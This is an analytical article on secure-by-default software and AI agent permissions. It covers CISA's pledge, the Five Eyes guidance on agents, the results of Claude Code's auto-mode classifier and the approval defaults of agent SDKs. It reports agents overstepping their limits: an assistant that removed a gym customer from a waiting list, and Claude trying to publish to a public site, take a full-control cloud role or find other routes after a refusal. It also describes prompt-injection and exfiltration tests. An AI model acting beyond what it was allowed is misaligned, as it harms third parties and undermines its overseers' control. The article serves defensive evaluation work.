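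CISA's ideal is no setting at all, because each setting gives users another decision to make. Read strictly, this is an argument against offering bypass mode in an agent SDK. CISA doesn't discuss that case, though it says the three principles also apply to makers of AI systems.

CISA concedes that these measures may raise development costs and that small vendors may struggle, but it expects vendors to save on maintenance and patches later. It is firmer about unsafe old features, which it wants vendors to remove even if that breaks customers' systems, because some customers will otherwise never upgrade. Google rolled back a cookie change for three months, which suggests that this is hard even for a vendor that controls the updates.

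### Loosening guides

Many vendors ship a product with risky defaults and publish a hardening guide, a list of settings customers should change to make it safe. According to CISA, many customers don't know these guides exist. Some guides require customers to write extra software, and others assume expertise most customers lack. The people who write the guides may not know how attackers work, so a customer can follow every step and still be exposed. Attackers can also use the guides to find weaknesses.

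CISA wants vendors to replace hardening guides with loosening guides. The product arrives locked down, and the guide explains which restrictions a customer might relax and what risk each change brings. *Joint Guidance Security by Design and Default*, the shorter edition from New Zealand's cybersecurity centre, already had a section on the idea.

A customer who never reads the guide stays exposed if it is a hardening guide and protected if it is a loosening guide. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly argued that faulty rules do less damage in a system that refuses access by default.

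When a product refuses something a customer needs, the customer may find a forum post before the vendor's loosening guide. The guide therefore probably works best if the product shows it when it refuses the request. The error message from Redis's protected mode is a very short guide of this kind.

CISA recommends that a senior executive at the customer approve in writing each decision to accept one of these risks, and that the board hear about such decisions regularly. A bank can do this when it changes how it runs its databases, but a builder who adds a line to a settings file to finish a task will not go through that process. A loosening guide for an agent SDK would have to work for that builder, perhaps with a sentence of warning beside each option. For example, the entry on approving all shell commands could warn that the agent will then be able to print the user's login keys.

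CISA also wants software to repeat an alert while it is in an unsafe state, like a car that chimes until the driver fastens the seatbelt, but says vendors should avoid causing alert fatigue. Approval prompts differ because they appear for individual actions even when the settings are safe. An SDK could instead show one warning each time a session starts in bypass mode.

CISA also says vendors should study how customers set up their products in practice and check whether the security features resist real attacks. The vendor of an agent SDK could, for example, measure the share of sessions that run in bypass mode.

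### The pledge of May 2024

CISA's guidance was voluntary, but Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described it as a step towards the Biden administration's goal of making software makers liable for vulnerabilities. At the RSA security conference in May 2024, CISA announced that 68 companies had signed its Secure by Design pledge, which was also voluntary. The Fast Mode's *68 Companies Sign Secure by Design Pledge by CISA* (2024) names Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, IBM and Lenovo among them.

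The number of signatories later grew to more than 180, according to ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge*, and by May 2025 CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* referred to "hundreds of companies". The pledge is mainly for makers of business software, but makers of consumer software and physical devices could sign too, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge*. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, worked with CISA on the text and welcomed the changes CISA made in response.

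Signers promised to work towards seven goals within a year:

- increase the use of multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password
- reduce or eliminate default passwords
- eliminate whole categories of vulnerability
- get more customers to install security patches
- publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities
- put more data in public vulnerability records
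- give customers more information about intrusions

Only the goals on MFA and default passwords concern defaults, and both leave vendors a lot of room. On MFA, CISA asked signers to "demonstrate actions taken to measurably increase the use of multi-factor authentication". A vendor could do that by turning MFA on by default, but also by sending reminders. The pledge sets no target, so an increase from 10 to 12 percent of users would seem to count. The 2023 guidance was more demanding. It recommended that administrators have MFA unless they opt out, and that the product keep prompting those without it.

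Signers promised measurable progress on default passwords over the year, whereas the British law banned shared passwords on new consumer devices. None of the seven goals covers what a program is allowed to do once it is running or which network address it listens on. A company could therefore meet all seven and still ship an agent that runs any command without asking.

### What the signers reported

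In The Record's *These major software firms took CISA’s secure-by-design pledge*, signers said six months after the launch that they had made significant security improvements. These were the companies' own accounts.

In June 2025, just after the first signers' year had ended, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from only ten of the hundreds of signers, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Microsoft and Snowflake. Other signers may have published reports that CISA did not list, and those that joined late still had time left. Companies with good results also had more reason to report.

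Some of the listed items announce changes to what customers can do. A Microsoft notice told customers to enable MFA by 15 October 2024. Snowflake, a cloud data company, said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Both changes go beyond a safer default because customers cannot simply keep the old setting. Their effects could also be measured, for example by comparing the share of accounts without MFA before and after the deadline.

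Other items describe new options, such as Rubrik's support for passkeys, which replace a password with a credential stored on the user's device. A new option makes safer logins possible, but it is weak evidence that customers use them, since people may keep a default even when they have other options, like the pension savers who stayed with their employer's default fund.

CISA states on the same page that it "does not enforce nor verify adherence to the pledge". It gives no common measure of progress and no comparison with companies that did not sign. Even if signers improved faster than other companies, the pledge might not be the cause, because companies that already planned to require MFA had little reason not to sign. A useful study would follow signers and similar non-signers from before the launch and compare how much each group changed.

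CISA's 2023 guidance offers an answer to the complaint about self-reporting, though the pledge did not require it. CISA asks vendors to publish evidence that outsiders can examine, while acknowledging that no single document will prove much. It also asks them to measure results among customers and release anonymised data, so that researchers can track progress across the industry. Such data would have helped show whether the pledge worked.

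The pledge carries no penalty, and CISA instead relied on customers to press vendors, an approach it calls "secure by demand". It advises companies to include secure defaults in their purchasing criteria, ask vendors hard questions and coordinate their requests with others in the same industry. Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser at CISA when it announced the pledge, defended the choice of goals by saying they address some of the most pervasive threats the agency sees. However, customers have to rely largely on what a signer publishes to judge whether it kept its promise.

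### CISA's priorities in 2026

CISA's *FY2024-2026 Cybersecurity Strategic Plan* included an objective to "drive development of trustworthy technology products". By June 2026 the agency had lost many staff, and lawmakers from both parties worried that it was too weak. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reports that the agency was trying to fill 329 "mission-critical" posts and expected to make about 180 job offers by the end of that month. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised "ruthless prioritization" of risks to federal networks and critical infrastructure.

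CISA published a new strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*, on 26 October 2026. Little of it concerns software vendors. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the agency will write data-based advice with its partners on making software safer and its supply chain easier to inspect. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) lists the strategy's other objectives, which mostly concern infrastructure operators, intelligence and emergency communications. The list includes no new commitment for vendors to sign, though Andersen called on "vendors and technology manufacturers", among others, to act now.

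The strategy does not necessarily end the programme. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026) reports that CISA will start a review of its services within 60 days and present a plan for carrying out the strategy within 180 days, which would be by late April 2027. The plan could bring back something like the pledge. But CISA is short of staff and has put critical infrastructure first, so it seems unlikely to start checking the default settings of ordinary business software.

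### Recommendations for agents

On 1 May 2026 CISA, the NSA and the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Together, the agencies represent all five countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. CISA (2026) said the risks include agents that gain more access than they should, unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability.

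The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls the guidance the first from the Five Eyes specifically on AI agents and counts over 100 recommendations. The agencies arrange them by stage and name the main audience for each. The table shows those that deal most directly with defaults, privileges and approval.

| Stage and main audience | Defaults | Privileges | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design: developers | None | Minimum permissions for approved tasks; a separate identity for each agent | Mandatory human approval for decision-making steps; a way to interrupt a running task |
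| Development: developers and vendors | Fail-safe defaults; logging on by default | An approved list of tools; no agent may change its own privileges | Approval by several agents for moderate stakes, plus a person for high stakes |
| Deployment: vendors and operators | The agent stops and asks a person when a situation is uncertain | Restricted access at first, widened in phases | A second agent checks new tasks against policy |
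| Operation: vendors and operators | None | Minimum privileges; credentials issued only when needed for high-impact actions; a check on every request | A person approves high-impact actions first; designers or operators decide which actions need approval |

An appendix adds general security measures that organisations should have in place before they use agents, including safe defaults and credentials that expire when a job is complete. It does not specify an audience.

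The agencies do not say whether a company that makes only an SDK counts as a developer or a vendor, and a builder could be a developer, an operator or both. No stage's advice is addressed to vendors alone. If an agent arrives with broad access, the vendor can say that operators should have restricted it, and the operator can reply that the same advice applied to the vendor.

The meaning of "secure by default" has also changed. In 2023 CISA used it for a product that is safe when it arrives, at no extra charge. In the agent guidance it is a heading in the deployment stage, above recommendations for when something goes wrong. The agent should stop and ask a person in uncertain situations, and keep some functions working if others fail. This advice is useful, but an agent could follow it and still start with access to every file on the machine. The guidance also doesn't recommend that vendors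 include protections free of charge or write loosening guides.

### Access that outlasts its purpose

The agencies are most specific about privileges. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent.

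The agencies recommend checking an agent's identity and authorisation at every request, since an attacker can exploit an old authorisation. A builder who follows this advice while using the common option of extending one approval to later calls to the same tool would still need an automatic check on each later call, though a person would not have to approve each one.

The agencies want a person to review actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (data or requests leaving the organisation's network). An agent that reads web pages makes such requests constantly, so following this advice literally would again produce so many prompts that they lead to approval fatigue. The guidance does not mention approval fatigue, although it notes that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It recommends sorting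 actions by likely impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would allow a builder to exempt ordinary web requests.

The agencies also say that people, not the agent, must decide in advance which actions need approval, but they recommend a second agent that checks tasks against policy. The two recommendations are compatible if people write the policy, but the second agent will still have to judge cases they did not foresee.

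In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guidance to a real case that ABC News had reported the day before. An AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. The directorate presented this as an example of an agent completing its task through an unintended shortcut.

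The person who lost a place on the gym class list was a third party with no control over the assistant's settings. The harm was minor, so a builder who required approval only for high-impact actions might well have let the change through. Requiring approval for any irreversible change to someone else's booking would have caught it, with few extra prompts for the user.

### How much work customers should do

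CISA wrote in 2023 that "relying on hardening guides simply doesn't scale". A list of more than 100 recommendations resembles a hardening guide. Because the list is vendor-neutral, readers must also work out which product setting implements each recommendation. An organisation that takes over an agent with loose defaults is left with the kind of hardening work that CISA had wanted to spare it.

The agencies suggest that vendors and operators use the design recommendations when choosing an agent, so a buyer could turn them into questions to ask before signing a contract. Like the "secure by demand" approach it follows, this depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A large bank can make a vendor answer, but a developer who downloads a free SDK has nobody to negotiate with.

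Customers also cannot leave all of the security work to the SDK vendor, which does not know which of a company's records are critical or what a particular agent needs to read. The vendor can ship an agent that has access to nothing outside its project folder and let the builder grant more. This default suits the agencies' advice to begin with restricted access and widen it in phases. With a permissive product, the builder has to add the restrictions first.

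The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work. They want organisations to put containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices mature, although companies usually buy agents for their efficiency. Mayer Brown notes that the guidance lacks the force of law but may influence what regulators and industry come to expect, and suggests that companies consider it when they manage risk through contracts. A large enough customer could insist on a contract clause that makes one of these recommendations binding on a vendor.

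## Claude Code: from asking first to automatic review

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to have a person approve an agent's high-impact actions and a second agent check its tasks against policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before each file edit or shell command. During 2026 Anthropic changed the default to auto mode, in which a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks proposed actions, does most of the reviewing. Anthropic has published figures on how people responded to the old approval requests and how many dangerous commands auto mode stops. These figures help answer, at least in part, whether the change weakened or strengthened Claude Code's safeguards.

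### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which called the old default "purposefully conservative". That default was safe, but Claude stopped for approval so often that people could not start a large task and walk away. Some developers avoided the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, which turns on bypass mode. Anthropic offered auto mode as a middle path. It warned that the classifier reviewing Claude's actions might let some risky ones through, and still advised people to use auto mode in isolated environments.

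At first, only Team customers could use auto mode, and an administrator had to approve it (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). Over the next four months, Anthropic opened it to more customers, including those on the Pro plan (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026), and removed the opt-in step for customers who use Claude through other companies' clouds (Classmethod, *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207*, 2026).

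| When in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March | Team customers can choose auto mode |
| May | Pro customers can choose it |
| June | Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds can choose it if they first set a variable |
| July | Cloud customers no longer need the variable |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode |
| By early October | Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and cloud |
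| Last week of October | Anthropic's planned date for the same default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the August change a week in advance. People who had never chosen a permission mode saw a notice in the product, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. People who had chosen one might be asked once whether they wanted to switch. If an administrator had fixed the mode, nothing changed.

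Respecting earlier choices is normally the considerate way to change a default, and Google did it with the HTTP warning in Chrome. In Claude Code it had the awkward effect of automatically moving cautious users but not the least cautious ones. Users who wanted to approve every command had no reason to choose a mode, because the default already did what they wanted, so Anthropic moved them to the new default. Users who had set bypass mode in a settings file kept it unless they agreed to switch.

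Cautious users who notice the change can switch back by pressing Shift+Tab. Vonk (2026) had switched to auto mode in June and knew what it did, but he objected in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it".

### What applies to companies and builders now

At the start of December 2026, auto mode was also the default for interactive sessions on Enterprise plans and API accounts, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Administrators can turn it off for their organisation and can separately forbid bypass mode. On the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, sessions using a model too old for auto mode start in the earlier mode, which Anthropic now calls Manual.

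The Agent SDK kept the strict default. Applications built with it start in Manual mode, as do scripts that run Claude Code without a person present. The SDK denies any call that needs approval unless the builder has supplied a rule, code or a callback function that approves it. If the builder forgets this step, the agent can't make those calls. This is a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense.

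Changing the SDK's default as well would have been riskier than changing the terminal product's. After a routine package update, existing applications could have begun running commands they had previously blocked, perhaps on a server that holds other people's data. A terminal user can at least see which mode is on.

The value `default` in a settings file could mislead builders, because it selects Manual mode, which is no longer the default for interactive sessions. An SDK application can also take its starting mode from a settings file that it loads, so the same code may behave differently on the builder's laptop and on the server.

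Anthropic also hosts agents for builders on its own machines. In November it changed a command for setting them up, so that a new agent's built-in tools get automatic review, labeled "Judge risky actions". Builders can opt out by choosing "run without asking", according to the Anthropic changelog, so automatic review is the stricter of the two choices for a hosted agent.

### How the classifier reviews a command

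Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, as the Agent SDK does. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, since a developer can usually undo an edit with version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Claude Code suspends some of the user's approval rules during auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. Many people had approved every command that starts with `python`, for example, which lets the agent write and run any Python program. If that rule stayed in force, the most dangerous commands would skip the review.

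According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the contents so that an attacker could not use them to give the classifier instructions. A separate check scans incoming material and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attack.

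The classifier decides in up to two passes. The first is a quick yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons at more length and may allow the action. Anthropic tested this in March on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What the figure measures | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
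| 52 real cases where Claude went beyond the request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass cuts the wrongful blocks in the first set from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets through more than twice as many of the dangerous actions. Like every vendor in the earlier cases, Anthropic had to choose between safety and friction. It could have shipped the first pass alone, but it gave up some safety in the new default to reduce friction.

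The 17 percent figure is the most important of these because it comes from actions Claude actually attempted. But it is based on only nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Asking Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) does not clearly give it permission to overwrite the shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated such requests as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

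When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, an unattended script that reached this limit stopped. According to the current documentation, such a script now continues without the blocked action, which is more convenient but removes a check on an agent that keeps trying.

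Finding another way may also mean using a different command to reach the same result. Claude Code's instructions to the agent briefly included wording in the autumn that a refusal covered the outcome, not just the exact command. Anthropic withdrew that wording on 7 October.

### The classifier's own defaults

By default, auto mode blocks many actions unless the user specifically asks for them. These include sending sensitive data to outside servers, deploying to production, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, merging a change that no person has approved, and starting another agent in bypass mode. Users can loosen some of these rules, but data exfiltration is in a category that the classifier should never approve, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

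Anthropic has mostly added to the list since March. For example, later versions block attempts to collect a cloud machine's own credentials. But Anthropic has loosened the list for one common action, pushing code directly to a project's main branch, the copy that everybody else works from. In March the classifier blocked this. Now it allows it by default, subject to checks on what the code contains. A user who wants a prompt before every push has to write a rule for it.

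Few users are likely to follow changes at this level. The starting mode is still "auto" even when what auto does changes, so a builder who tested it in March may be relying on a block that no longer exists. Anthropic can also run the review on its own servers, which gives it some of the control Google has over Chrome, including the ability to introduce changes gradually.

In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, Anthropic moved most shell commands from a system based on permission to one based on exclusion. Commands used to run only after somebody allowed them, but now they run unless the classifier blocks them, so a mistake is more likely to go unnoticed. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict, Claude Code still follows the older principle and refuses the action.

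### What people did with the prompts

Claude Code users had begun approving actions automatically well before Anthropic replaced the old default of asking first. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a study from early 2026 in which Anthropic analysed its own usage data. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

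Some of that difference may arise because people who reach 750 sessions are heavy users, who may have been readier to trust the agent from the start. The study also found that experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This kind of supervision works only if the person is watching and the damage happens slowly enough to stop.

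By August, Anthropic's data showed that users approved 97 percent of the prompts they saw, up from the 93 percent it had reported in March, though the two figures may come from different samples. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June, 49.5 percent of active terminal users had written at least one rule approving shell commands in advance, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. And 62 percent had at some time used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

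Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If these are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about a quarter of all users had in effect allowed any shell command. Either way, many people who appeared to be in the strict mode would never have seen a prompt for some of the most dangerous commands.

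The 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that users approve commands without reading the prompts. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer also approves 97. Anthropic contrasts the rate with the 39 percent of Claude's plans that users reject, and Vonk thinks this contrast makes the 97 percent figure meaningful. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Testing whether users read the prompts requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

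### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier.

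Anthropic published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement, and the other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Of the 806 commands that only one of the two stopped, the classifier stopped 800.

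Requiring approval from both the classifier and the person would have stopped 943 commands in this experiment, or 89.6 percent, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. A second reviewer helps most when it notices what the first one misses, but the testers caught only 5 percent of the commands the classifier allowed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked. So the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot.

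People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in Anthropic's data. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

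Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low score, since testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. They may not have understood what the commands would do, or may not have read them at all. They may also not have cared, because the code was not theirs and a deleted folder would not have affected them. A developer with a live customer database open in another window has much more reason to read the prompt.

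That objection is serious, but the gap is large. If people were five times as careful with their own projects as the testers were, they would stop 68 percent of dangerous commands, still well short of the classifier's 89 percent. To match it, they would have to read nearly every prompt. Some people habitually do, but the experiment cannot show how many.

The classifier's 89 percent is also open to some doubt, because Anthropic chose the commands, and "clearly dangerous" ones are probably easier for a model to recognise than ambiguous cases in which Claude goes a little beyond what someone asked. The March version missed 17 percent of real cases of this kind, against 11 percent here. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The March test did measure wrongful blocks, at a rate of 0.4 percent, but it only partly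 fills this gap because it used Anthropic's own employees.

Anthropic also tested people only with the existing prompt, not with a better one. Google's redesign of a browser warning page had nearly doubled the share of people who heeded the warning. Showing far fewer prompts, perhaps only for actions that a classifier had already found suspicious, might have helped people even more. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had started to build such a system. A small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the rest to a person through Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

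### Real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

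Unlike the experiment, this comparison includes people with something to lose. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose, hypothetically, that users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Nothing suggests that the real numbers look like this, but the published shares can't rule it out. The number of harmful sessions per thousand sessions of any kind would settle the question.

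People also choose their mode according to the task. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, one of the customers Vorwerck interviewed, normally uses auto mode but checks each action by hand when working on production systems. The Nuro engineer does the same when Claude reviews other people's code. An agent can delete a production database only in a session that has access to one, so if cautious people do their riskiest work in manual mode, manual sessions can contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better.

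Gusto also found that about 10 percent of its sessions included at least one blocked action, and Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. Wrongful blocks alone could equally explain the figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them has about a one in ten chance of at least one wrongful block. The engineer at Gusto said that the few blocks he saw made sense, which is better evidence than the 10 percent figure.

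### Staged attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic the ones that got past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

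On that second set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The combined figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because Anthropic had been able to study the first set. Anthropic also cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7 percent is not an estimate for ordinary work. Apollo did not test human reviewers, so its results show that the classifier improved but not whether it outperforms a person.

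A third test seems more impressive but is weaker evidence about auto mode. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try prompt injection on Claude Code and on OpenAI's competing product, Codex. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. But in bypass mode, which has no classifier, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if those were the same three models. The models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the classifier, so it had almost nothing left to block.

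The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model. Attacks optimised against the current models might succeed more often, and the classifier might then matter more.

### Who tested, and what nobody compared

Anthropic ran or commissioned the main comparisons, or supplied the product and worked with the testers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* refers to "internal and independent testing", but repeats Anthropic's figures and adds no test of its own. Apollo used attacks that Anthropic never saw, which guards against tuning to the test, but Anthropic still largely chose what to compare.

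Anthropic compared auto mode with people clicking through permission prompts and, in the injection test, with bypass mode. It did not compare auto mode with a sandbox, although its engineers had described sandboxing in March as the other solution to approval fatigue. They considered sandboxing safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any tool that needs access to the network or the rest of the machine breaks the isolation.

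A comparison would have been useful because a sandbox and a classifier fail in different cases. Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A sandbox that permitted only approved network addresses would also have stopped this, without judging Claude's intent. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. A sandbox that let the agent contact the cloud provider would probably have allowed this, while the classifier detected that the role did not match the request.

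Users can combine sandboxing with the classifier. In the current version, a sandboxed command has no network access by default. Claude lists the addresses the command needs, and the classifier reviews them along with the command. Approval gives the command access to only those addresses and doesn't carry over to other commands.

### Pressure from customers, or a default already gone

Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to drop the prompts. It says auto mode users at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted the feature produce about 25 percent more pull requests. The comparison probably overstates the effect, since early adopters tend to be heavy users anyway, and a pull request may still need work or never be merged. Vorwerck adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Longer runs make expensive models more useful and bring in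 more revenue from accounts that pay by usage. Anthropic was confident enough of the benefit to stop charging subscribers for the classifier.

The speed of the change supports the same interpretation. In March Anthropic recommended auto mode for isolated environments and said it was no substitute for careful review on high-stakes systems. Five months later auto mode was the starting mode on ordinary laptops. The August announcement dropped the advice about isolation and kept the advice about high-stakes production changes in a sentence near the end. As late as November, Ganglani (2026) wrote in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that Anthropic had "quietly" changed the default for everybody. "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic announced the August change in a long post, but the claim does suggest that some users had missed it.

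The other interpretation is that the strict default had stopped protecting people before Anthropic removed it. The outside commentator thezvi made this case in April in the newsletter post *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, arguing that auto mode was not entirely safe, but that many people had been approving requests mostly without thinking, which wasn't safe either. By Anthropic's numbers, the person at the prompt stopped about one dangerous command in seven, and a quarter of sessions had no prompts at all. For those users, a classifier that stops eight or nine in ten dangerous commands is a stricter default, although it interrupts them less.

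Most people had kept the strict default, as the research on inertia would predict, so "already abandoned" overstates what happened to the settings. Three quarters of interactive sessions did not start in bypass mode, and half of active terminal users had never written a shell rule. But the default gave them little protection, because approval prompts depend on someone reading them, whereas a localhost address protects a database even when its owner isn't paying attention.

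The second interpretation fits the typical user better, even allowing generously for the weaknesses in Anthropic's studies, but the first fits the minority who did read each command. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them, and the August change moved them to it without asking. The choice of replacement also shows commercial pressure. Anthropic could have dealt with the unread prompts by making a sandbox the default, but it picked the remedy that requires less of the user.

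The effect of the new default depends largely on which mode the new auto mode users came from. Anthropic could publish this, since it already counts sessions by starting mode. If the share of sessions that start in bypass mode has fallen well below the 25 percent it reported in August, the new default has reached the people who had given up the most protection. If the share is still near 25 percent, auto mode has mostly replaced prompts for people who were still getting them.

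## What agent SDKs ship with and how builders change it

Claude Code users can see which permission mode they are in and change it with a keystroke. People who use an agent that another company built with an SDK usually can't, so they depend on the SDK's defaults and any changes the builder made. Several popular SDKs let the model call the builder's own functions without anyone's approval unless the builder adds a check. Anthropic's SDK is an exception because its default is strict.

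### Functions the builder wrote

A custom tool is a function that the builder writes and offers to the model, such as one that cancels an order or looks up a customer. Vercel's *Tool Approvals*, which covers an SDK for web developers, gives the clearest description of an open default, in which tools run automatically when the model calls them unless the builder sets an approval rule. OpenAI and Microsoft also have builders mark the individual tools that need a person's approval. The table's entries for LangChain, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) come from the survey by Wang and colleagues.

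| SDK | What governs a custom tool call | What the builder sets | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | The SDK refuses a call that needs approval unless a rule, code or a person grants it | Allow rules, a review function, or `bypassPermissions` | December 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The call runs unless the builder marked the tool | `needs_approval` | Undated page |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The builder marks functions that need approval | `approval_mode="always_require"` | Undated page |
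| Vercel AI SDK | The call runs | `toolApproval` | Undated page |
| LangChain | The builder can pause the run and ask a person | `interrupt()` or approval middleware | April 2026 |
| CrewAI | The builder limits which tools each task can use | Tool lists and output checks in Python | April 2026 |
| Google ADK | The permissions of the connected accounts limit the agent | Account permissions, Google Cloud roles, a sandbox called gVisor | April 2026 |

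In the OpenAI, Microsoft and Vercel SDKs, the setting adds a check. A builder who never hears of the setting has no check, and a colleague reading the code would see no sign that one is missing. In the Claude Agent SDK, a builder has to write a line of code to remove the checks, and colleagues can see that line.

The open default is reasonable up to a point. The builder wrote the function, knows what it does and chose to give it to the model, and ordinary software libraries don't ask for confirmation before calling a function the programmer gave them. But the model picks the arguments. A builder who offers a function for cancelling orders has accepted that the agent will cancel some orders, but not that it will cancel a particular one because of a sentence in an email it read. Vercel recommends approval for tools that spend money, change data, run code or send messages, but these tools run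 without approval until the builder requires it.

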